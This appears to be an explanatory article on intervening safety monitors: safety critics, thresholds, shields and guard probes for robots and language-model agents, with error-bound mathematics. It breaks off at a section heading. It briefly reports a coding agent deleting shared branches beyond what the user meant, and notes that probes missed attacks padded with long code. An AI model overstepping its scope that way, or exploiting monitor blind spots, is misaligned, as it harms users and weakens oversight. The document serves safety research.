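# How errors in a monitor's danger estimates limit its safety

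## Monitors that step in on their own predictions of danger

An intervening monitor checks the actions an agent proposes and blocks or replaces the ones it predicts to be dangerous. The agent may be a walking robot, a chatbot, or a program that runs commands on someone's computer. The monitor's prediction, called its danger estimate, usually comes from a model trained on past failures, because in most settings nobody can list in advance every way an action could go wrong. These estimates are sometimes wrong, so the monitor will let some dangerous actions through and stop some harmless ones.

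Much of the theory comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can learn by trial and error without doing too much damage. Widely used language models now run under this kind of monitor too. Since August 2026, a classifier has screened commands by default for most individual and team users of Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

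### The intervention rule

A few terms from reinforcement learning make the rule precise. The *state* $s$ is the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's joint angles and speed, or the conversation and files available to a coding agent. An *action* $a$ is what the agent does next. A *policy*, usually a neural network, picks an action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives an event $t$ steps ahead $\gamma^t$ times the weight of one now. A *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of some quantity if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on.

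That quantity can be reward or harm. A critic is a learned value function, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward critic and a cost critic by the same formula, with costs in place of rewards. A *safety critic* is a critic for cost or failure. If failure ends the episode and $\gamma = 1$, the true value it estimates is the probability that the agent ever fails.

The monitor compares the learned estimate, written $\hat{Q}$, with an intervention threshold $\varepsilon$:

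$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } \hat{Q}(s, a_{\text{proposed}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{if } \hat{Q}(s, a_{\text{proposed}}) > \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The second line needs a *backup policy* to act in the agent's place. This can be a cautious controller, a canned refusal, an instruction to try again, or a human.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 0.20 screens such commands. The numbers in the table are invented. "True danger" is the chance that the command destroys work somebody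 needed.

| Proposed action | True danger | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shared branches that match a pattern | 0.60 | 0.35 | Blocked, rightly |
| The same command, after the user approved a similar one earlier | 0.60 | 0.10 | Allowed: a miss |
| Delete one local branch whose work is already merged | 0.01 | 0.25 | Blocked: a false alarm |
| List the branches | 0.00 | 0.01 | Allowed, rightly |

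A *miss*, or false negative, is a dangerous action that the monitor lets through, and a *false alarm*, or false positive, is a harmless action that it blocks. An error in the estimate changes the outcome only when it moves the estimate across the threshold. The estimate in the top row is off by 0.25 and the estimate for the local branch by 0.24, but only the second error crosses the threshold, so the monitor mishandles only the local branch.

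No threshold fixes both of this monitor's errors. Catching the dangerous action it missed requires a threshold below 0.10, while avoiding the false alarm requires one of at least 0.25. Because the monitor gave the harmless action a higher danger estimate than the dangerous one, any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous action also flags the harmless one. Adjusting the threshold helps when the estimates mostly rank dangerous actions above harmless ones, but the designer still has to trade misses against false alarms.

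### How a safety critic learns

The standard historical example is SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced for simulated robots. The paper starts from the observation that people can easily recognise a failure once it has happened (the robot is on the floor, the cube has dropped out of the hand) but struggle to specify beforehand which states and actions lead there. The designers therefore supply only a label $I(s)$, equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The agent first practises in an environment where failures are tolerable, and a critic learns from those failures to predict how likely an action is to lead to one. The agent then learns a harder task, with actions blocked when the critic rates them too likely to end in failure.

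A plain classifier trained on the labels could only recognise a failure that had already arrived. To predict failures further off, SQRL uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of the next one:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

$s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The value is 1 in a failure state and the discounted average of the next step's value anywhere else. Training computes the right-hand side for recorded steps, using a slowly updated copy of the network, and moves the network's own output towards the result. This update is called a *Bellman backup*. Over many repetitions, the 1s at the failures spread backwards to the actions that led to them.

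With a discount factor of 0.7, an action that makes a fall certain on the next step has a true value of 0.7, and the values for certain falls two and three steps away are 0.49 and 0.343. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore pass an action that makes a fall certain in three steps and block only the next action, which may be too late. Raising the discount factor gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that with too high a value, the danger estimates spread across so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

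A Q-function predicts outcomes under a particular policy, so a monitor's danger estimates depend on which policy its critic learns about. If SQRL's critic learned from everything the agent did in practice, including its random early actions, even a careful action would look dangerous because something reckless usually followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy, which is the agent with the critic's own veto in force. The critic therefore estimates how likely failure is if an action goes ahead and the filter stays on. If the filter is later loosened or switched off, those estimates no longer describe the system.

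The filter samples several candidate actions from the agent's policy, discards those whose danger estimate exceeds the threshold, and picks among the rest, favouring those the agent was more likely to take. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimate. During practice, the procedure seeks out actions just under the threshold, because data there helps the critic most.

SQRL comes with a proof that, under four assumptions, every policy that arises while the agent learns the new task keeps its discounted probability of failure at or below the threshold.

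1. The critic's estimates equal the true failure probabilities for every state and action it has experienced.
2. Any step that can lead into a failure state does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Rare accidents are excluded.
3. The practice data cover all the states and actions that come up in the new task.
4. Every state short of failure offers an action that leads to another such state.

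These assumptions are strong. With a threshold of 0.05, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mishap already violates the second. The fourth rules out irrecoverable states. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb, which has not crashed yet but which no steering or braking will save. The first removes estimate error altogether, though a buyer of such a monitor would want to know about that error. Srinivasan and colleagues say they make the assumptions for the analysis "(but *not* in our experiments)".

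In the experiments, failures became rarer but did not disappear. On a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell around 5% of the time, and roughly three times as often without the critic. On the third task, turning a cube in a robotic hand, SQRL dropped the cube least of all the methods, but an agent with no safety critic did the task better. This result hints at *over-intervention*, where a monitor steps in too often, or where it cannot help, and the loss in performance outweighs the harm prevented.

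SQRL has no separate backup policy, so its filter falls back on the agent's own options. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave Recovery RL a second policy, trained only to lower the danger estimate, which takes over whenever the estimate exceeds the threshold. Before the main training, they also collected failures on purpose, in the navigation tasks by steering the agent at the nearest obstacle. In simulation, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In most tasks, though, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations happened. The critic had predicted the danger correctly, but the backup had failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this encouraging, since a human could take over at that point. Even a perfect danger estimate would not have prevented most of those failures unless it had come earlier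 or the backup had been better.

### Shields computed from a known model

Where designers have a full model of the environment, they can calculate the danger instead of learning it from failures. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, do this for the arcade game Pac-Man and for robots in a warehouse. They use model checking, a technique that works through a mathematical model exhaustively, to find for each action the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state afterwards, assuming the agent plays as safely as it can from then on. A *shield* then blocks the actions that compare badly with the safest one available. With a strictness setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1, an action stays available if

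$$\delta \cdot \text{danger}(a) \le \text{danger of the safest action}.$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ the shield allows any move whose danger is at most twice that of the safest move. The limit is 0.04 if the safest move has a danger of 0.02, and 0.80 in a bad position where the safest move has a danger of 0.40. The relative rule always allows at least the safest move, whereas a fixed threshold below 0.40 would block every move in the bad position and need a fallback.

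These values are exact only for the model. Jansen and colleagues' model bases the probabilities of opponents' moves on counts of what opponents did in smaller training arenas. If opponents behave differently in play, the danger values will be wrong even though the shield calculates them correctly. An error in the model is at least easier to inspect than one in the critic.

The method also needs a model small enough to check. Jansen and colleagues made theirs small enough by keeping only the parts relevant to safety, which left fragments at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. No one has a comparable model of a cluttered table seen through a camera, or of everything a shell command might do on a company's servers, so monitors in those settings have to learn to estimate danger.

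### The same rule over language models

A *guard model* is a separate classifier that reads a chatbot's input or output. In the simplest version, which *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) formalizes, the chatbot answers if the classifier's label is "safe", and otherwise the system substitutes a fixed refusal, which is the backup policy. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, uses an explicit threshold. It refuses any prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more, and sends prompts to review if the classifier is too uncertain about them. It also has a stricter threshold of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more unsafe prompts.

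An *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, needs less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A score above the threshold $\tau$ triggers a countermeasure in place of the normal reply. Command classifiers for coding agents, such as Claude Code's auto mode, apply the same threshold rule to shell commands. They may use a prompt instead of a numerical threshold, and an instruction to err towards blocking then has the same effect as a low threshold.

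Most guard models and probes are only partly like a safety critic, because they judge the text they are given, while a critic predicts what will happen later. *ProbGuard* (2026) is closer to a critic. It estimates, from the first part of a reply, the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. Its training target for each opening is the share of unsafe completions when the chatbot completes that opening many times. Repeating a robot's fall many times is harder, which is one reason safety critics depend on Bellman backups.

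*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes monitors that flag an agent's whole sequence of steps if any single step crosses the threshold. If each harmless step had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per step or per run.

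### Four ways an estimate goes wrong

*Optimism* is the systematic underestimation of danger. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost critics' estimates in two standard algorithms with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low during training. The common remedy is *pessimism*, deliberately raising the estimates, usually where the monitor is uncertain. Recovery RL, for instance, trains two critics and uses the higher danger estimate.

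A *coverage gap* is a set of situations for which the monitor had little or no training data. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, trained on short prompts, missed about 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks that came with a very long stretch of computer code. The probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, so checking only for false alarms would not have revealed the problem.

A monitor is *miscalibrated* when its stated probabilities of danger don't match how often danger follows, for example when only half of the actions it scores 0.9 end badly. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.463 in a confidence score for language-model agents. A standard statistical correction reduced the error to 0.006.

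With a *wrong prediction target*, the estimate may be accurate and still not settle whether to step in. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both have a failure risk of 0.82. A stronger model could rescue one of them by taking over, but the other can't be rescued, so the sensible choice is to stop. The two agents differ in *intervention value*, the expected outcome if the monitor steps in, which has to be compared with the expected outcome if it does not. No rule based on the risk score alone can treat both agents correctly, so the near-perfect recalibration left the loss from bad intervention decisions unchanged.

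It helps to identify which error a monitor has before fixing it, because the wrong fix may leave the error in place. Recalibration does not correct a monitor that predicts the wrong thing, and more data from familiar situations does not make up for missing data from unfamiliar ones.

### Opposite signs in the literature

From here on, a higher estimate means more danger. Many sources use the opposite convention. In Sue and colleagues' filter, a high Q-value means *safe*, and the agent's action goes ahead only if its value is above the threshold. "Overestimated safety" in a paper of that kind and "underestimated cost" in Gao and colleagues' paper are the same error, optimism. So is the "cost underestimation" that *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found in a widely used baseline. The convention also changes the remedy, since a pessimistic method with two critics uses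 the higher of their estimates if they estimate danger and the lower if they estimate safety.

A function's name doesn't always show whether a high value means safety or danger. SQRL calls its function $Q_{\text{safe}}$, although a high value means that failure is likely. Raising the threshold makes SQRL more permissive but Sue and colleagues' filter stricter, and raising $\delta$ also makes Jansen and colleagues' shield stricter. The quickest check is to find the line where the backup takes over and see whether this happens above or below the threshold.

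In theory, the threshold in Sue and colleagues' robot experiment should be 0. On a real soft robotic limb, whose movements their simulator predicted only to within about 15 degrees, they had to raise it to 90 to keep the limb within bounds. This made the monitor very conservative, because higher values on their scale mean less danger. On the usual scale, where higher values mean more danger, the intervention threshold dropped from 0 to −90. Raising it to 90 on that scale would have made the monitor almost useless.

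## Calculating how estimate errors turn into failures

Once the signs are correct, a designer can calculate how much harm a given error in the danger estimate could do. The calculation below comes from SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), a method for training robots under an intervening monitor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves an upper limit on how often the monitored agent fails, and that limit depends partly on the monitor's error. The limit also grows with the length of the run, so an error that hardly matters over ten steps can make the guarantee useless over a thousand.

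### The advantage rule

SAILR needs a backup policy, written $\mu$, that is reasonably safe from the start of a run. For a wheeled robot it might simply brake until the robot stops. The danger estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the predicted chance of failure if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup controls every step after that. (SQRL's critic, by contrast, assumed that the agent would carry on with the filter in place.) $\hat{Q}(s,\mu)$ is the estimate if the backup acts now as well. The monitor steps in when

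$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of difference an *advantage*, although here a larger value is worse. It measures how much danger the agent's action adds compared with handing over to the backup immediately. The intervention threshold $\eta$ is the most added danger that the designer will accept in a single step.

The guarantee concerns the discounted probability of failure, $F$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $F$ is the chance that the agent fails during a run in which every step has a 1% chance of being the last. The average run lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is about 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

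### How far an estimate may fall short

Wagener and colleagues measure the monitor's error by comparing each estimate with the estimates one step later. Count the danger of a failure state as 1. The rule is *σ-admissible* if, in every state short of failure and for every action, the estimate lies between 0 and $\gamma$ and

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + \sigma \;\ge\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(s',\mu)\big].$$

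The right-hand side is the average danger estimate in the next state, with the backup in charge, discounted by one step. If an action has an estimate of 0.10 and leads to states with an average estimate of 0.15, the right-hand side at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.1485, and the estimate is too low by 0.0485. The slack $\sigma$ must be at least as large as the biggest such shortfall anywhere.

The estimates are never below the true danger when $\sigma = 0$. When $\sigma$ is positive, they can be too low by as much as $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, because each estimate may fall short of the next and these shortfalls add up. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a shortfall of 0.0485 at every step would allow a total error of 4.85, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

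A designer can check the condition on recorded steps without knowing the true danger of anything, since both sides consist of the monitor's own estimates. But the check covers only situations in the record, and the theorem applies only if the condition holds everywhere.

### From one step to a whole run

Theorem 2 of the SAILR paper states that, whatever the agent does, the filtered agent's probability of failure satisfies

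$$F \;\le\; \hat{Q}(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma+\eta,\;2\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$\hat{Q}(s_0,\mu)$ is the estimated danger of using the backup from the start, averaged over starting states if there are several. The cap of $2\gamma$ rarely matters, because the bound exceeds 1 long before $\sigma+\eta$ reaches it.

The proof rests on the *performance difference lemma*, which Wagener and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). It compares what happens in a run with any guess about what would happen. Let $f(s)$ be a guess at the danger in state $s$, equal to 1 at a failure. At each step, record how much the guess changes:

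$$\gamma f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t).$$

Now add these changes over the run, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The first step contributes $\gamma f(s_1)$ and the second takes the same amount away again. All the intermediate guesses cancel like this. If the agent fails at step $T$, what remains is $\gamma^T - f(s_0)$, and if it never fails, only $-f(s_0)$ remains. The average of the first part over many runs is $F$, so

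$$F - f(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(\gamma f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the sum stops at a failure. This is an exact identity for any guess, however bad. The rest of the proof takes three steps.

1. Use the monitor's own estimate for the backup as the guess, $f(s) = \hat{Q}(s,\mu)$. By σ-admissibility, the average change after an action $a$ is at most $\sigma + \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,\mu)$.
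2. The difference $\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,\mu)$ is the advantage that the monitor checks. If the monitor let the agent's action through, it is at most $\eta$. If the backup acted, it is zero on average. Either way the change is at most $\sigma + \eta$.
3. The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the changes add up to at most $(\sigma+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$.

The theorem depends on the backup's danger only at the start, because the monitor's checks limit how far the agent can drift from there. The backup therefore doesn't need to be safe everywhere.

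Step 3 is a little wasteful, since it counts steps that would have come after a failure. Leaving them out reduces the total weight to $(1-F)/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $F$ gives a sharper bound that always stays below 1:

$$F \;\le\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\hat{Q}(s_0,\mu) + \sigma + \eta}{(1-\gamma) + \sigma + \eta}.$$

This version appears inside the published proof but not in the theorem. (One line of that proof has $F$ where $1-F$ belongs, but the formula after it is correct.)

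### What an error of 0.001 costs

Suppose a learned estimate is within $\delta$ of an admissible one for every state and action. This $\delta$ is unrelated to the strictness setting of Jansen and colleagues' shield. In the worst case for the condition, the current estimate is too low by $\delta$ and the next state's estimate is too high by $\delta$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\delta$. The error therefore raises $\sigma$ by at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$, which is Wagener and colleagues' approximation result.

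At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 therefore raises $\sigma$ by 0.00199. Dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.01$ gives 0.199, so an error of 0.1 percentage points adds almost 20 percentage points to the bound on failure. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer runs, with $\eta = 0$ and a backup whose estimated danger at the start is 0.

| Discount factor | Average run | Bound with an error of 0.001 | Sharper bound | Error that makes the simple bound empty |
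|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.199 | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1.999 | 0.667 | 0.0005 |

A bound on a probability is uninformative once it reaches 1, because no probability exceeds 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the looser bound reaches 1 with an error of about 0.005. The sharper bound is about 0.5 at that error, which is still informative but too high to use in a safety case.

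These figures are worst cases, and the worst case is easy to construct. Suppose the backup has a true danger of 0 and the agent's preferred action has a true danger of 0.002, but the monitor rates both at 0.001. Each estimate is off by only 0.001, but the two are equal, so the monitor allows the action even with $\eta = 0$. An agent that takes this action at every step fails with probability $0.002/(0.01+0.002)$, or one in six.

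Testing can't establish the accuracy that long runs require. It takes about 6,000 repetitions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that one action in one situation has a danger below 0.0005. But a coding agent that issues a thousand commands in a session encounters many different situations, most of them only once.

The threshold $\eta$ enters the bound in the same way as the error. To keep its contribution below 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.99$, a designer would have to set $\eta$ to 0.0005 or less. Thresholds like 0.2 or 0.43 can be much larger because they apply to the total danger of an action or a text, while $\eta$ is an allowance that the agent can use again at every step.

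Looking ahead with a model reduces $\sigma$. Wagener and colleagues show that $k$ steps of exact planning multiply it by $\gamma^k$. This helps much less in long runs than in short ones. Sixteen steps remove about 81% of $\sigma$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 15% at $\gamma = 0.99$, where halving $\sigma$ takes 69 steps. The planning also has to use the true dynamics, which a designer with a learned monitor usually doesn't have.

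### Underestimates cost safety, overestimates cost performance

$\sigma$ has to grow only where an estimate is too low compared with what follows. If the monitor overestimates the danger of a proposed action, the condition easily holds and the rule merely blocks more. Underestimating danger is what breaks the safety bound, and Gao and colleagues found that standard cost critics err in that direction.

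The rule subtracts the estimated danger of the backup from that of the agent's action. If all the estimates were too low by the same amount, the error would cancel and the monitor would make the same decisions as a perfect one. But overrating the danger of the backup can cause a miss, because the agent's action then looks harmless by comparison. That was half of the problem in the one-in-six example. So "pessimistic" has to mean high estimates for the agent's action and low ones for the backup. In one version of SAILR, Wagener and colleagues trained two networks for each quantity, then subtracted the lower of the two backup estimates from the higher of the two action estimates.

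False alarms have a cost of their own. SAILR trains an agent under the monitor and then deploys it without one. During training, an intervention ends the episode from the learner's point of view and brings a penalty of −1, which teaches the agent to stay away from actions that the monitor would block. If the monitor wrongly blocks good actions, the agent never learns to use them. Let $P$ be the chance that the best policy would be overridden at some point in a run. The trained agent's total reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most

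$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma},$$

plus whatever the learning algorithm itself fails to achieve.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ matters much less here than in the safety bound. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the highest possible total is also $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss is at most a fraction $2P$ of that maximum. The proof gives a tighter fraction, $(2-\gamma)P$, which is about half as large at $\gamma = 0.99$. If overestimates would block the best policy in 10% of runs, the agent loses at most about 10% of the maximum reward. For underestimates, the maximum does not grow with this factor, because a failure probability cannot exceed 1 however long the run lasts.

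That asymmetry is a reason to lean towards pessimistic danger estimates in long runs, provided the backup is harmless. The theorem accounts for no harm from a bad backup beyond its danger at the start, and whether stepping in improves the outcome needs to be measured.

### Errors count only where the agent goes

Assuming a uniform error of $\delta$ is pessimistic, because the performance difference lemma averages over only the states the filtered agent visits, weighted by discounting. If the monitor made the full error in the table's $\gamma = 0.99$ row on only one in a hundred visited steps and no error on the rest, the addition to the bound would fall from 0.199 to 0.002.

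A monitor with a low average error on test data may still be unsafe, because the agent's actions affect which states it visits. Blocking an action closes one route to the reward, but a route whose danger the monitor underrates stays open. If the open route yields a high reward, training moves the agent towards it, and an error that affected one step in a hundred may come to affect most of them. The average error can therefore be quite different for the agent after further training than for the agent that produced the test data.

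Theorem 2 avoids this problem because it holds for every possible agent, including one that seeks out the worst errors. For the same reason, its bound is very loose for an agent that doesn't seek them out. A designer who wants to use the smaller figure, based on visited states, has to measure it on the current agent and again whenever the agent changes.

### When no action is safe

The monitors introduced earlier, including SQRL and Recovery RL, compare the danger estimate itself with a threshold. Wagener and colleagues argue that this approach can be too conservative in states where the backup doesn't help. The table compares a threshold of 0.20 on $\hat{Q}$ with an advantage threshold of 0.05, using invented numbers for a walking robot.

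| Situation | Estimate for the agent's action | Estimate for the backup | Threshold on $\hat{Q}$ | Threshold on the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.02 | 0.01 | Allow | Allow |
| Close to a ledge | 0.15 | 0.02 | Allow | Step in |
| Slipping, backup could still help | 0.90 | 0.40 | Step in | Step in |
| Slipping, backup no use | 0.85 | 0.90 | Step in | Allow |

In the last row, a threshold on $\hat{Q}$ replaces the agent's action with one that is more likely to fail. The advantage rule keeps the agent's action, which is the better choice if the estimates are right. Like Jansen and colleagues' relative rule, it always allows at least one action, because the lowest estimate can't exceed the backup's average. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed threshold, so its shield needs a separate case for states where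 that threshold would block every action.

A state where the monitor blocks every action can also distort what the agent learns. Wagener and colleagues give an example in which one path earns a reward of 1 and then reaches such a state. If the penalty for an intervention is small enough, the best plan under the monitor is to collect the reward and accept the penalty. Without the monitor, the same plan leads straight to a failure.

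The advantage rule can miss danger that builds up gradually. With a threshold of 0.05, an agent can raise the danger from 0 to 0.05, then to 0.10, and so on past 0.5 without triggering an intervention, because each step also worsens the backup's position. A threshold of 0.20 on $\hat{Q}$ would have stopped this after a few steps. The advantage rule also gives no warning in the last row of the table, where a human might want to know that the robot is about to fall. A designer can use the advantage to decide who acts and the danger itself to decide when to raise an alarm.

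### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in 2021 on two simulated robots. A point-shaped robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so most of the highest-reward path was off limits. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. They used 10 random seeds for the point robot and 8 for the half-cheetah, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated failure probability of 0.01.

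For the point robot, the backup braked to a stop. One version of the monitor learned its estimates from 10 million simulated examples. Two others predicted the outcome with a physical model, and one of those models set the robot's mass to 0.5 instead of 1. All three versions had fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, earned more reward and were safer once deployed. On the half-cheetah, Wagener and colleagues report orders of magnitude fewer violations than the comparison methods, with rewards similar to those of CPO, a standard algorithm for learning under constraints. They show the violation counts only in graphs.

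The theorem's bound does not explain this. The learned monitor for the point robot used $\eta = 0.08$, which alone adds 8 to the bound, and one of the half-cheetah monitors used $\eta = 0.2$, which adds 20. Wagener and colleagues computed the danger estimates from a cost that began to rise before the robot reached the forbidden region, starting half a unit away for the point robot. This gave the monitors separate protection by making the estimates pessimistic, which could offset a fair amount of error.

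When Wagener and colleagues removed that margin, the results for the point robot matched the theory much more closely. Only the monitor with the correct physical model still gave both high reward and safe training. They attribute the other two monitors' failure to estimate errors that made $\sigma$ large. With the wrong mass and no margin, violations compounded during training, and the deployed agent's reward and safety both got worse. Restoring the margin led to far fewer violations, even though the mass was still wrong.

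One of the half-cheetah monitors used a simple heuristic that intervened if the next step would take the body part out of a slightly narrowed height range. It allowed no violations during training, but the agents trained under it were consistently unsafe when deployed alone, so an agent can avoid violations under a monitor without having learned to be safe. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the monitor blocked every action in some states, as happened in their small example.

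### Limiting the total danger of a run

Some risk remains even without estimate errors. Setting $\sigma$ to zero in Theorem 2 leaves $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, because small permitted risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about shields computed from an exact model. Jansen and colleagues' shield limits the extra danger of each action, but the paper shows that an agent can take a series of permitted actions and still exceed a limit on the whole run.

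They also prove that no monitor can both keep every agent within such a limit and leave every safe agent alone. In their example, an agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a fatal action, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to fail. A monitor that sees the agent in one room cannot observe what it would have done in the other. To keep the second agent within the limit, the monitor has to block the fatal action in at least one room, and this interferes with a safe agent that would take the fatal action only in that room.

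*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run and adds the remaining budget to the agent's state. If the agent's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the action that the critic rates safest. The agent may therefore take an action half the time even if always taking it would break the limit, whereas an ordinary shield would rule that action out. The paper's bound on expected cost during training depends only on the accuracy of the backup's critic, so the budget controls how much risk is permitted, but errors in the critic's estimates can still push the actual risk above that level.

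### A shield whose errors shrink

If the monitor keeps learning while the agent does, its errors might eventually stop mattering. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove a result of this kind in *RECREG*. Like Recovery RL, RECREG trains a separate backup policy, here to minimise the chance of ever failing. At step $t$, the shield allows the agent's action if the chance of failure, with the backup in control afterwards, is below an allowance $\varepsilon_t$. The allowances sum to at most $\varepsilon$, the limit for the run.

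Goodall and Belardinelli's first theorem bounds the probability of failure over the whole run by $\varepsilon$ if the shield's checks are correct and the backup's own danger from the start is below $\varepsilon$. The proof adds up the allowances but omits the backup's danger from the start. Suppose the shield rejects the agent's first action, and the backup takes a step that fails with a probability of almost $\varepsilon$. If the agent survives, it can still use the allowances for the later steps, so the total may approach $2\varepsilon$. The bound needs a separate term for the backup's danger from the start, as in SAILR's bound.

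Dividing the budget makes the allowances very small. A limit of 0.01 over 100 steps leaves 0.0001 per step, and the estimates have to be accurate enough to check that. Goodall and Belardinelli's second theorem gives the amount of experience that suffices if the shield estimates the environment's dynamics by counting what happened. Each action in each state needs a number of visits on the order of

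$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, $\varepsilon'$ the permitted error, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ now the chance that the estimates are off by more than the theorem permits. The square comes from the same accumulation as in SAILR. An error in the dynamics grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the error per step may be at most $\varepsilon'/H$, and halving a sampling error takes four times as much data. With $H = 30$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the squared term alone is 9 million, and the formula multiplies it by the number of states.

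Goodall and Belardinelli's third theorem shows that, in the long run, the shield's decisions converge on those of a shield with perfect knowledge. They write that the check "may be wrong at first but (almost surely) stops making mistakes." The theorem applies to environments small enough for a table with an entry for every state and action. It also assumes some technical conditions and that any excessive danger shows up within a fixed number of steps.

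The theorem puts no limit on how long "at first" lasts or how many failures happen in the meantime. The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. A shield that works well prevents this, and an action that it wrongly blocks produces no data to correct the mistake. The designer can allow the necessary failures in a simulator, but on a physical robot or a company's servers they are the failures the shield is meant to prevent.

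Goodall and Belardinelli's results for a small version of Pac-Man show how much of the problem remains after a realistic amount of training. The target safety probability was 0.99, and the figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, with 10 random seeds.

| Version | Source of the danger estimates | Probability of a safe episode | Reward (best about 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known dynamics | 0.997 | 0.995 |
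| Model-based | Dynamics estimated from counts | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| Model-free | Danger learned directly | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | No shield | 0.396 | 0.989 |

The three shields follow the same rule but get their danger estimates from different sources. With exact estimates, the agent met the target and gave up almost no reward. The model-free shield prevented most of ordinary Q-learning's failures, but its agent failed in 10.6% of episodes, about ten times the permitted rate. The model-based shield came close to the target, but its agent earned almost no reward. In several smaller environments, the model-free and model-based shields both met their targets. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the shortfalls occurred mainly in larger environments, where there is more to explore and estimate.

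They also built a version with neural networks for tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. On one navigation task, it cut the violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%, while the reward fell from 22.2 to 17.3. It used an allowance of 0.01 at each step of a 1,000-step episode, for a total of 10. The first theorem guarantees nothing at that total, so the evidence for the shield here is the measured violation rate.

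## Finding and correcting optimism in a learned safety critic

Underestimating danger breaks SAILR's bound, and ordinary training tends to produce underestimates. This happens because training repeatedly picks the action with the lowest danger estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the lowest if its error is negative.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

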